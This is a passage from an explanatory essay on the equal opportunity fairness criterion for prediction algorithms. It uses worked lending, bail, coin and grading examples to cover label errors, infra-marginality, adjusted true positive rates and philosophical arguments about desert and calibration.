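Now suppose the records wrongly list half of B's repayers as defaulters. Only 40% of B's strong applicants then appear to repay, so a lender that trains a model for accuracy alone will refuse everyone in B. Equal opportunity prevents this, because the lender would have to refuse everyone in A too and lose many good loans. Of the rules that satisfy equal opportunity on the faulty records, the one with the fewest apparent errors approves the strong applicants in both groups. This is the best rule, and the lender has found it without knowing that the records were wrong.

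Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal base rates, that the best rule selects the same share of each group and makes errors equally often in both, and that the wrong labels fall at random on group B's members with good outcomes. If the records contain no other errors, the method works when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0$$

where $r$ is group B's share of all applicants, $\eta$ is the error rate of the best rule, and $\nu$ is the share of B's good labels that the records list as bad. In the example, $r$ is 1/3, $\eta$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.5, so the left side is 0.33 and the condition holds. If B makes up at most a third of applicants and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the method works for any $\nu$ below 1.

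Recidivism is harder to predict. The unconstrained classifier that Zafar and colleagues trained on ProPublica's data was wrong about a third of the time. With that error rate and two groups of equal size, the method works only if the records mislabel fewer than half of group B's non-reoffenders. The recorded base rates in those data also differ by race, so Blum and Stangl's assumptions could hold only if the true rates do not.

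Equal opportunity can also fail because of other kinds of error. The next table shows how the best rule, which approves the strong applicants, would look with different errors in group B's records.

| Records | Selection rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, correct | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, correct | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, half of repayers listed as defaulters | 50% | 80% | 40% |
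| Group B, half of repayers missing | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, half of defaulters listed as repayers | 50% | 60% | 20% |

A criterion can lead to the best rule only if that rule appears to satisfy it. When the records list repayers as defaulters, the best rule appears to violate equalized odds, because B's false positive rate looks too high. When repayers are missing from the records, the best rule appears to violate demographic parity. When the records list defaulters as repayers, the best rule appears to violate equal opportunity, because the people counted as repayers include many weak applicants who would default.

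Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity fails both when labels are wrong and when records are missing, but their counterexample involves only missing records. Changing a label does not change a selection rate, so demographic parity also leads to the best rule in the example with mislabeled repayers. Blum and Stangl also prove that equalized odds can succeed when repayers are missing. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) uses that result as a case study for its method of adding known biases to data and checking whether a fairness constraint recovers the best rule.

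Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) reached similar conclusions with different assumptions in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*. In their model, the groups can have different base rates, and the decision maker sets a cut-off on a continuous score. When some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes are recorded as bad, demographic parity and equal opportunity still hold on the true labels, but equal false positive rates do not. When some of the advantaged group's bad outcomes are recorded as good, demographic parity and equal false positive rates hold, but equal opportunity generally fails. If the error is in the scores instead of the labels, all three criteria usually fail.

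However, a rule that still satisfies the criterion may not be a good one. In Liao and Naghizadeh's first case, the lender raises its cut-offs for both groups and earns less than it would with correct records, whereas Blum and Stangl's lender finds the best rule. The results differ because Blum and Stangl's applicants are either strong or weak, so a moderate number of wrong labels does not change which applicants the constrained lender approves. With a continuous score, some applicants are always close to the cut-off, and even a few wrong labels can move the cut-off past them.

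Liao and Naghizadeh also tested their results on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. They treated the recorded repayment rates as correct, then lowered the rates for Black people. A lender without a fairness constraint soon refused every Black applicant, and each fairness criterion prevented this. Equal opportunity raised the cut-offs less than demographic parity did. When a lender equalized false positive rates on the altered data, the rates differed by up to 4 percentage points on the correct data, compared with less than 1 point without the errors.

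They also changed labels in the Adult census data and a German credit dataset. The results mostly followed the theory, except that equal opportunity held in the German data even after they relabeled some older applicants' bad outcomes as good. They explain that there were few such applicants to relabel and that the true positive rates were already high.

Whether equal opportunity can correct for errors in a court's records therefore depends on the kind of error. If police arrest innocent members of one group, the error resembles the one Blum and Stangl studied, and equal opportunity may help. If police fail to catch offenders, as Fogliato and colleagues' data suggest often happens with violent crime, the error is closer to the one in the last row of the table, and equal opportunity may lead the court to a worse rule.

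All these results on wrong labels also assume a regular pattern of errors. Blum and Stangl, for example, assume that good labels are equally likely to be wrong for strong and weak applicants. Real errors may depend on where people live, which may also affect their scores. In the first example of mislabeled defendants, the measured benefit was wrong because the judge treated innocent people with bad records as reoffenders. Valdrighi and colleagues' 2026 formula covers another uneven pattern, in which only people the decision maker refused are mislabeled.

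### Two causes behind the same statistics

Even with perfectly accurate labels, we may not be able to tell why an equal-opportunity gap exists. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios in which the groups, labels and scores have the same statistics but the scores seem unfair for different reasons. We can describe both as lending decisions.

There are two equally large groups, with $A = 1$ for one and $A = -1$ for the other. The label $Y$ is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. About 88% of the first group repay, compared with 12% of the second.

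In the first scenario, the lender knows each applicant's financial history, $X_2$, which equals $Y$ plus random noise. The history is equally informative for both groups, and a lender that used it alone would satisfy equalized odds. But the lender can predict repayment better by also using group membership, or a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The most accurate score is $X_2 + A$, which gives two people with the same financial history different scores if they belong to different groups.

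In the second scenario, the lender knows each applicant's wealth, $X_3$. The first group is wealthier on average, and an applicant's chance of repaying depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is $X_3$, which does not use group membership. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender would have to use $X_3 - A$ instead, which gives the poorer group a higher score at the same level of wealth.

The most accurate score has the same statistics in both scenarios. If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, it approves 98% of the repayers in the first group and 50% in the second, whichever scenario holds. In the first scenario, the lender can remove this gap by ignoring group membership, while in the second, it has to start using group membership. Many people would support the first change and object to the second, or at least want a different justification for it.

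Hardt and colleagues call a test *oblivious* if it uses only the group, the label and the score or decision. Equal opportunity, equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration are all oblivious, so each necessarily gives the same result in both scenarios. Adding data on financial history, wealth and language would not solve the problem without some knowledge of what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of their criteria as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness, and they do not treat meeting the criteria as proof of fairness.

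Wrong labels make the problem worse. In the court example, group B's records are the same whether all 500 recorded reoffenders committed a crime or only 400 did. An auditor cannot tell which is true by any calculation based on those records, and needs outside evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered.

Information about how officials made their decisions can also help. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) studied prosecutors' charging decisions after about 20,000 felony arrests. They show that researchers can measure racial discrimination in charging even if the police discriminated when making the arrests. To do so, they must compare similar cases and have data on any information that influenced the prosecutors and differed by race. But this method measures discrimination only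 in charging decisions about people already arrested, so it cannot show whether the arrests were fair.

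## Is it fair to compare only people with the same outcome?

Even if every label were correct and we knew which refused applicants would have repaid, it would not be obvious that a lender acts unfairly by approving a smaller share of would-be repayers in one group than in another. Much of the disagreement is about what an applicant who would repay is owed by a lender that cannot know they would.

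### The case for comparing would-be repayers

A bank refuses loans because some borrowers default, so refusing someone who would repay is a mistake that harms that person. If the bank makes this mistake more often in one group than in another, the people it wrongly refuses in the first group seem to have a complaint. The gap in conditional group benefit measures the difference in how often the mistake happens in the two groups.

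A related argument rests on the principle that like cases should be treated alike. In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, Stewart (2024) asks what each criterion would require if it had to hold for every possible grouping of people, not only by race or sex. Calibration would require perfect prediction, and equalized odds would require the same score for everyone with the same label. By the same reasoning, equal opportunity would require the same decision for everyone who would repay. Stewart finds this ideal appealing but incomplete, because a lender could meet it by giving everyone the same score, or by scoring all the repayers below all the defaulters.

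The principle of treating like cases alike also doesn't specify which likeness matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to it. One side compares people with the same outcome and the other compares people with the same score. When making the decision, a judge can see whether two people have the same score, but not whether they will have the same outcome.

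*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) strengthens Cole's argument that the decision maker should bear the burden of poor predictions, by showing that uncertainty affects groups differently. When predictions are imprecise, lenders tend to wrongly refuse people from groups with lower averages and wrongly approve people from groups with higher averages. A capable applicant from a lower-average group is therefore less likely to get a loan than an equally capable applicant from a higher-average group, even if nobody at the bank is prejudiced.

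### What the criterion assumes about desert

Hardt and colleagues took the name "equal opportunity" from a much older debate in political philosophy. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, Heidari, Loi and colleagues identify what someone must believe for the statistical criteria to express the philosophical ideal.

They start from a model that economists use. A person's *circumstance* $c$ covers everything they cannot be held responsible for, such as the family they were born into. Their *effort* $e$ covers everything that can justify giving one person more than another, which may include talent as well as hard work. A policy $\phi$ satisfies the version of equal opportunity associated with the philosopher John Rawls if

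$$F^{\phi}(\cdot \mid c, e) = F^{\phi}(\cdot \mid c', e)$$

for all circumstances $c$ and $c'$ and every level of effort $e$. Here $F^{\phi}$ is the distribution of how well people do under the policy. Two people who make the same effort must have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances.

To apply this to predictions, Heidari and colleagues replace effort with $d$, the benefit a person ought to receive given what they are responsible for. If $a$ is the benefit the person actually receives, their advantage is

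$$u = a - d$$

Suppose that $a$ is the decision and $d$ is the true label. A repayer who gets no loan then has an advantage of −1, and a defaulter who gets one has an advantage of +1. Everyone else has zero. If people with the same $d$ must have the same prospects in every group, the result is equalized odds. Other assumptions about $a$ and $d$ lead to other criteria:

| Criterion | What a person ought to get ($d$) | What a person gets ($a$) |
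|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The true label | The decision |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision |
| Equal predictive values | The prediction | The true label |

The last row uses a different theory, luck egalitarianism, which allows effort to depend on circumstances and on the policy. It assumes that people are responsible for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues give drunk driving as an example. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash, because luck decides which ones do.

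This defense of equalized odds works only if all repayers are equally deserving and their circumstances played no part in their repaying. That is hard to believe about loans, since a careful borrower may default after losing a job and a careless one may repay with a parent's money. Heidari and colleagues warn that true labels may reflect past injustice and that people should check this assumption for the decision in question before relying on equalized odds.

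Their argument also requires more than equal opportunity, as they note in passing, because the Rawlsian condition covers every level of desert, including that of people who would default. A lender that equalizes only true positive rates needs a further reason to ignore these people, such as the view that they have no claim to a loan and so no grounds to complain about how often others like them get one.

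Heidari and colleagues use the same framework to reinterpret the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. If the two criteria rest on different views of what people are responsible for, and at most one view is right for a given decision, there is usually no moral reason to want both criteria.

### One standard, unequal benefits

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is at least 80%. Each group has 1,000 applicants.

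| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance | 500, of whom 450 would repay | 200, of whom 180 would repay |
| Applicants with a 70% chance | 500, of whom 350 would repay | 800, of whom 560 would repay |
| Base rate | 80% | 74% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Conditional benefit (TPR) | 450 of 800 (56%) | 180 of 740 (24%) |

The lender applies the same standard to everyone and judges risk correctly. Yet someone who would repay is more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. This is because most people in B who would repay are in the 70% class, which the lender refuses in both groups.

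Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, brought this problem to the attention of computer scientists. Economists and statisticians already knew it as *infra-marginality*, from research on discrimination by people. Whether a lender treats groups differently depends on how it treats the marginal applicants, who are right at the cut-off, but error rates also depend on everyone far from the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a gap in error rates may mean that the groups face different cut-offs, which would suggest discrimination, or only that their risks differ. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) notes that practitioners still commonly use these rates to look for bias.

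Closing the gap would force the lender to treat people with the same risk differently. If it keeps its loans to group A, it has to approve about 338 of the 800 people in group B with a 70% chance of repaying, while refusing all 500 people in group A with the same chance. It would then approve 54% of group B and 50% of group A, so equal opportunity would favor B even more than demographic parity does. An 80% cut-off makes sense for a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The extra loans would cut such a lender's profit by almost half and lead to about 101 more defaults.

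The lender could instead refuse more than half of the safest people in group A, which would help nobody. Heidari and colleagues mention that some egalitarians avoid this "leveling down" by accepting any inequality that makes the worst-off group better off. Under that principle, the lender would not have to cut group A's loans, but it would no longer have to equalize anything.

Hegarty and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*, propose a different repair. Their *adjusted TPR* is the true positive rate a group would have if its risks were distributed as they are in a chosen reference group. In the notation of the lending example, where $r$ is a person's chance of repaying, it is

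$$\text{aTPR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}\{r_i \ge 0.8\}\; r_i\, w(r_i)}{\sum_i r_i\, w(r_i)}$$

where the weight $w(r)$ is the share of the reference group with chance $r$ divided by the share of the person's own group with that chance. If group A is the reference, each person in B with a 90% chance counts 2.5 times (50% divided by 20%) and each person with a 70% chance counts 0.625 times. B's 180 approved repayers become 450, and its 560 refused repayers become 350. The adjusted rate is 56%, the same as in group A, so the whole gap came from the distribution of risk.

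Hegarty and colleagues also tried the measure on hospital data. The model predicts which patients will die within six months, so that doctors can offer them palliative care in time. The benefit is a referral, and it is meant for the patients who will die.

The adjusted rate is better understood as a replacement for equal opportunity than as a correction to it, because it compares people with the same risk rather than the same outcome. If the risk estimates are accurate and all groups face the same cut-off, the adjusted rate is the same for every group by construction. A gap is therefore useful evidence that the estimates are wrong for one group or that the cut-offs differ. The result also depends on the reference group (with B as the reference, both rates would be 24%), and it becomes unreliable when one group has almost nobody at risk levels that are common in the other.

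### Coins and course grades

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives an example in which the base rates are equal. A defender of equal opportunity therefore can't explain it by different base rates, as they might explain the lending example.

Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

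| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correctly predicted, among heads (TPR) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrongly predicted, among tails (FPR) | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

If we count a prediction of heads as the benefit, the algorithm violates equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity. It also violates every other criterion on Hedden's list of eleven except calibration within groups. Yet it ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact about each person, and makes the best predictions possible. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, so none of the criteria it violates can be necessary for fairness.

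Hedden asks only whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group, and accepts that race, unlike room assignment, has a history of oppression and affects people's lives. But one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't always necessary for fairness. Hedden also allows that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that a court might respond to injustice with different cut-offs for different groups. The point about cut-offs matters because equal opportunity is a criterion for decisions. A judge could accept everything Hedden says about predictions and still have a reason to equalize release rates among people who would not reoffend.

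Long argues against equal error rates in decisions as well. Long defines the false positive rate as most research on risk tools does, so it equals 100% minus the conditional benefit. In Long's main example, a teacher grades two sections of a course, and some papers truly deserve an A while the rest deserve a B.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
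| Bs given | 10, of which 2 are wrong | 20, of which 4 are wrong |
| A papers that get an A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper but got a B. He complains that the same mistake would have been much less likely in section 1. Long replies that it would not have been, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way and a B is wrong 20% of the time in either section. Long argues that Filbert therefore has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, and so no complaint of unfairness based on his section. Without such a complaint, Long concludes, the unequal rates are not unfair.

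The first step holds only if the teacher ignores the section. Suppose the teacher marks down borderline papers in section 2, knowing that the section is weaker. This might make the grades better calibrated, but Filbert's paper could then have earned an A in section 1, so he does have a reason to prefer section 1. The corrected risk model in Coots and colleagues' audit could have the same effect, since a Black applicant rejected under it might have received a loan with the same application if they had been white.

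Long could answer that the complaint is then really about the use of race, which would be open to objection whatever the error rates were. That seems right, but it limits what the argument proves. The argument is strongest against complaints about a gap that arises from applying a single standard to the same information, as in the 90% and 70% example, and weaker when calibration itself depends on knowing someone's group.

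Long's second argument is that equal error rates would sometimes hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Suppose a city gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County have the higher rearrest rate, so equalizing the error rates could require a higher cut-off for them. Equal opportunity could require this too. If the city paid everyone with a medium or high COMPAS score, ProPublica's counts imply that 72% of Black defendants who reoffended would get the money, compared with 52% of white defendants who reoffended. The city could close the gap by paying more white defendants, but also by paying fewer Black defendants.

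Long suggests that equal opportunity seems fair at first sight because we confuse it with a lottery. If 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip that has room for 120, a fair lottery gives each of them a 20% chance of missing out, so men and women miss out at the same rate. The organizers know who qualifies, but a judge does not know who would reoffend and in general can equalize the rates only by using different cut-offs for different groups.

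Equalizing the rates would not give each qualified person the same chance either. In the lending example, the average chance of a loan for people in group B who would repay would be 24% or 56%, but individual chances would differ. Those in the 90% class would be certain to get a loan, and those in the 70% class would have a 42% chance. In group A, those in the 70% class would have no chance.

### Defending equal error rates

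Stewart mentions that the philosopher David Gray Grant defends a revised version of equalized odds, in which whether a person qualifies is already settled when the decision is made. In Hedden's coin example, this depends on the bias of the person's coin rather than how it lands. Everyone with a coin above 50% counts as a heads person, and the algorithm identifies all of them, so the true positive rate is 100% in both rooms. The revised rate is also 100% in both groups of the lending example, because everyone whose real chance of repaying is above the cut-off gets a loan.

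Grant's criterion can still be violated when evidence is misleading. Suppose some people in group B seem to have a 70% chance of repaying but actually have a 95% chance, and the lender can't see this because these applicants grew up without bank accounts. The lender then refuses people who qualify, more often in B than in A. Grant argues that social disadvantage tends to produce such misleading evidence. For example, a court may treat a lack of legitimate job opportunities as a sign of risk in someone who is not dangerous.

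This answers Hedden's example, but it no longer compares people with the same *outcome*. It also loses the main practical advantage of equal opportunity, that an auditor can test it once the outcomes are known, because records show who repaid but not each person's real chance of repaying. Grant supports the revised criterion mainly with judgments about examples and leaves open why fairness requires it.

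The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but the judge must also decide what to do, and each kind of error harms someone. She therefore compares the balance between the two kinds of error across groups. According to Hedden, she treats an unequal balance as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof.

The philosophers Babic and Johnson King reach a similar position from the idea that a decision maker should care equally about every group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they measure care by the ratio of false positives to false negatives and treat a difference between groups as a first sign of unfairness. In ProPublica's data, this ratio was about 1.5 to 1 for Black defendants and 0.8 to 1 for white defendants, counting non-reoffenders with a medium or high COMPAS score as false positives and reoffenders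 with a low score as false negatives. On this view, the scores seem to reflect a greater willingness to risk jailing people who would not reoffend if they are Black.

But the ratio has the same weakness as the true positive rate. In the lending example, the lender refuses 350 repayers and approves 50 defaulters in group A, a ratio of 7 to 1. In group B it refuses 560 repayers and approves 20 defaulters, a ratio of 28 to 1. Yet the lender weighs a lost loan against a default in the same way for both groups, so it cares equally about them in the most direct sense. The cut-off is a better measure of that weighing than the ratio of errors, provided the risk estimates are accurate.

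Hellman's emphasis on harm is more persuasive than the ratio, and Long largely shares it. Long accepts that cut-offs may differ if mistakes hurt one group more, and thinks that pretrial detention may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities. Long adds that the harm may grow with the number of people wrongly jailed, because a neighborhood that has already lost many harmless residents may suffer more from each further loss. A court that acted on these reasons would release more Black defendants, and might narrow the gap in conditional benefit considerably. But it would stop when the harms balanced, even if the rates were still unequal.

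Another reply is that the lender may be at fault for knowing so little about group B. Lazar and Stone, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. Suppose rent records would split people in both groups with a 70% chance of repaying into equal halves with chances of 95% and 45%. With the same 80% cut-off, the conditional benefit would rise to 86% in group A and 76% in group B, and the gap would shrink from 32 percentage points to 10. If the lender could buy those records cheaply and did not, it would struggle to convince group B's repayers that using a single cut-off was fair enough.

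### Is calibration any better?

Calibration is the only criterion that Hedden's example does not rule out. Hedden also argues for it on the grounds that a score should be equally good evidence whatever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and that calibration for one group does not determine what a score means for a particular person.

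In Hu's example, a score of 8 is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has this score. Among people who score 8, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. A judge can't tell from calibration by race which of these numbers to use for Emily. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Calibration for every possible group would solve it, but only a perfect predictor could achieve that, because one possible group consists of the people about whom the predictor is wrong.

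Hu's argument weakens the claim that calibration protects individuals while other criteria protect only groups. It does not strengthen the case for equal opportunity, because Hu finds the same problem in other group statistics. An applicant who would repay a loan also belongs to many groups, each with its own true positive rate.

Another argument against calibration, made in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, is that we do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring amounts to unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Hedden's own discussion raises a further difficulty. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B a 30% chance. Then only scores based on the room are calibrated. If fairness also requires ignoring group membership, the two requirements conflict. Hedden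 would give up the requirement to ignore group membership, but someone who does not want courts to score people by race might give up calibration instead.

### Can a future outcome support a claim today?

An innocent person on trial has a claim to be acquitted, even though the court does not know who is innocent. It is not obvious why someone who would repay a loan should lack a similar claim to receive one just because the lender does not know who would repay.

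A defendant's guilt or innocence is already a fact at the time of the trial, but a loan applicant's repayment has not happened yet and may depend on luck. Two applicants with the same income, habits and intentions may each have a 90% chance of repaying, and one of them may default because of an accident next year. Equal opportunity then counts only the one who repays, although nothing about them differs when the lender decides. Repayment may also depend on the decision itself, since someone who would repay a cheap loan might default on an expensive one.

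We can read the criterion without relying on facts about the future. When the risks are accurate, the expected conditional benefit is a selection rate in which each person counts in proportion to their chance of repaying. In the lending example, a person with a 70% chance counts as 0.7 of a repayer. But this reading removes much of the complaint on group B's behalf, because the people the lender refuses in group B have a 70% chance of repaying, and the lender also refuses everyone in group A with that chance.

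The claim is therefore strongest when the label records something already true, such as whether a patient has a disease or a paper deserves an A, and weakest when the outcome is close to random. Lending and bail fall in between. We cannot tell exactly where from outcomes alone, because a wrong prediction may come from chance or from missing information. If better data could have identified the repayers, they can reasonably complain about the lender's ignorance. If nothing could have, it is hard to say what the lender owed them beyond what it owed everyone with the same risk.

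### When the whole group is the right comparison

Conditioning on the outcome takes the outcome as given. Suppose group B would have had the same risks as group A if employers had paid its members fairly, so that 800 of them would have repaid instead of 740. The conditional benefit leaves out the 60 people who defaulted because of low pay, so a lender can fully satisfy equal opportunity while passing the effects of that injustice on to them.

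Demographic parity does count them. In the framework of Heidari and colleagues, it is the right criterion if everyone is equally deserving. The economist John Roemer takes a less extreme view, measuring a person's effort by their rank within their own group. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this with four job applicants. Alice has five years of education and Anna has three, while Ben has seven and Bob has five. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so on his view they should have the same prospects, even though Alice has no more education than Bob. If the benefit is a job or a loan, treating equal ranks alike means selecting the same share of each group.

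In the lending example, this rule would approve half of each group, including 300 people in B with a 70% chance of repaying, about 90 of whom would default. Liu and colleagues showed that a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal, so the rule may harm some of the people it is meant to compensate. In bail decisions, the harm may fall on victims of crime. The unconditional share is easier to defend when the benefit also helps people with a bad label, as a place in a training program might.

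Hedden would rather correct the injustice elsewhere, and compares this to how a city might handle a charge for driving in crowded areas. The charge may be unfair to poorer drivers, but the city can keep it and cut their taxes. Similarly, a society could leave accurate risk scores alone and pay reparations or reform its criminal justice system. This is a good answer for a government that will do those things, but it is less helpful to a lender or a judge, who cannot make such changes and still has to decide about the applicant or defendant in front of them.

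Fairness may sometimes require ignoring real differences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, airport security scans everyone's bags, although some passengers pose much less risk than others. Whether loans or bail should work like this depends partly on how the decisions affect people afterwards, which comparing rates cannot show. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear connection with people's lives, and that we have to study the institutions that use them. For instance, a court could release equal shares of two groups and still harm one group more if its members were more likely to lose their jobs while in jail awaiting a hearing.
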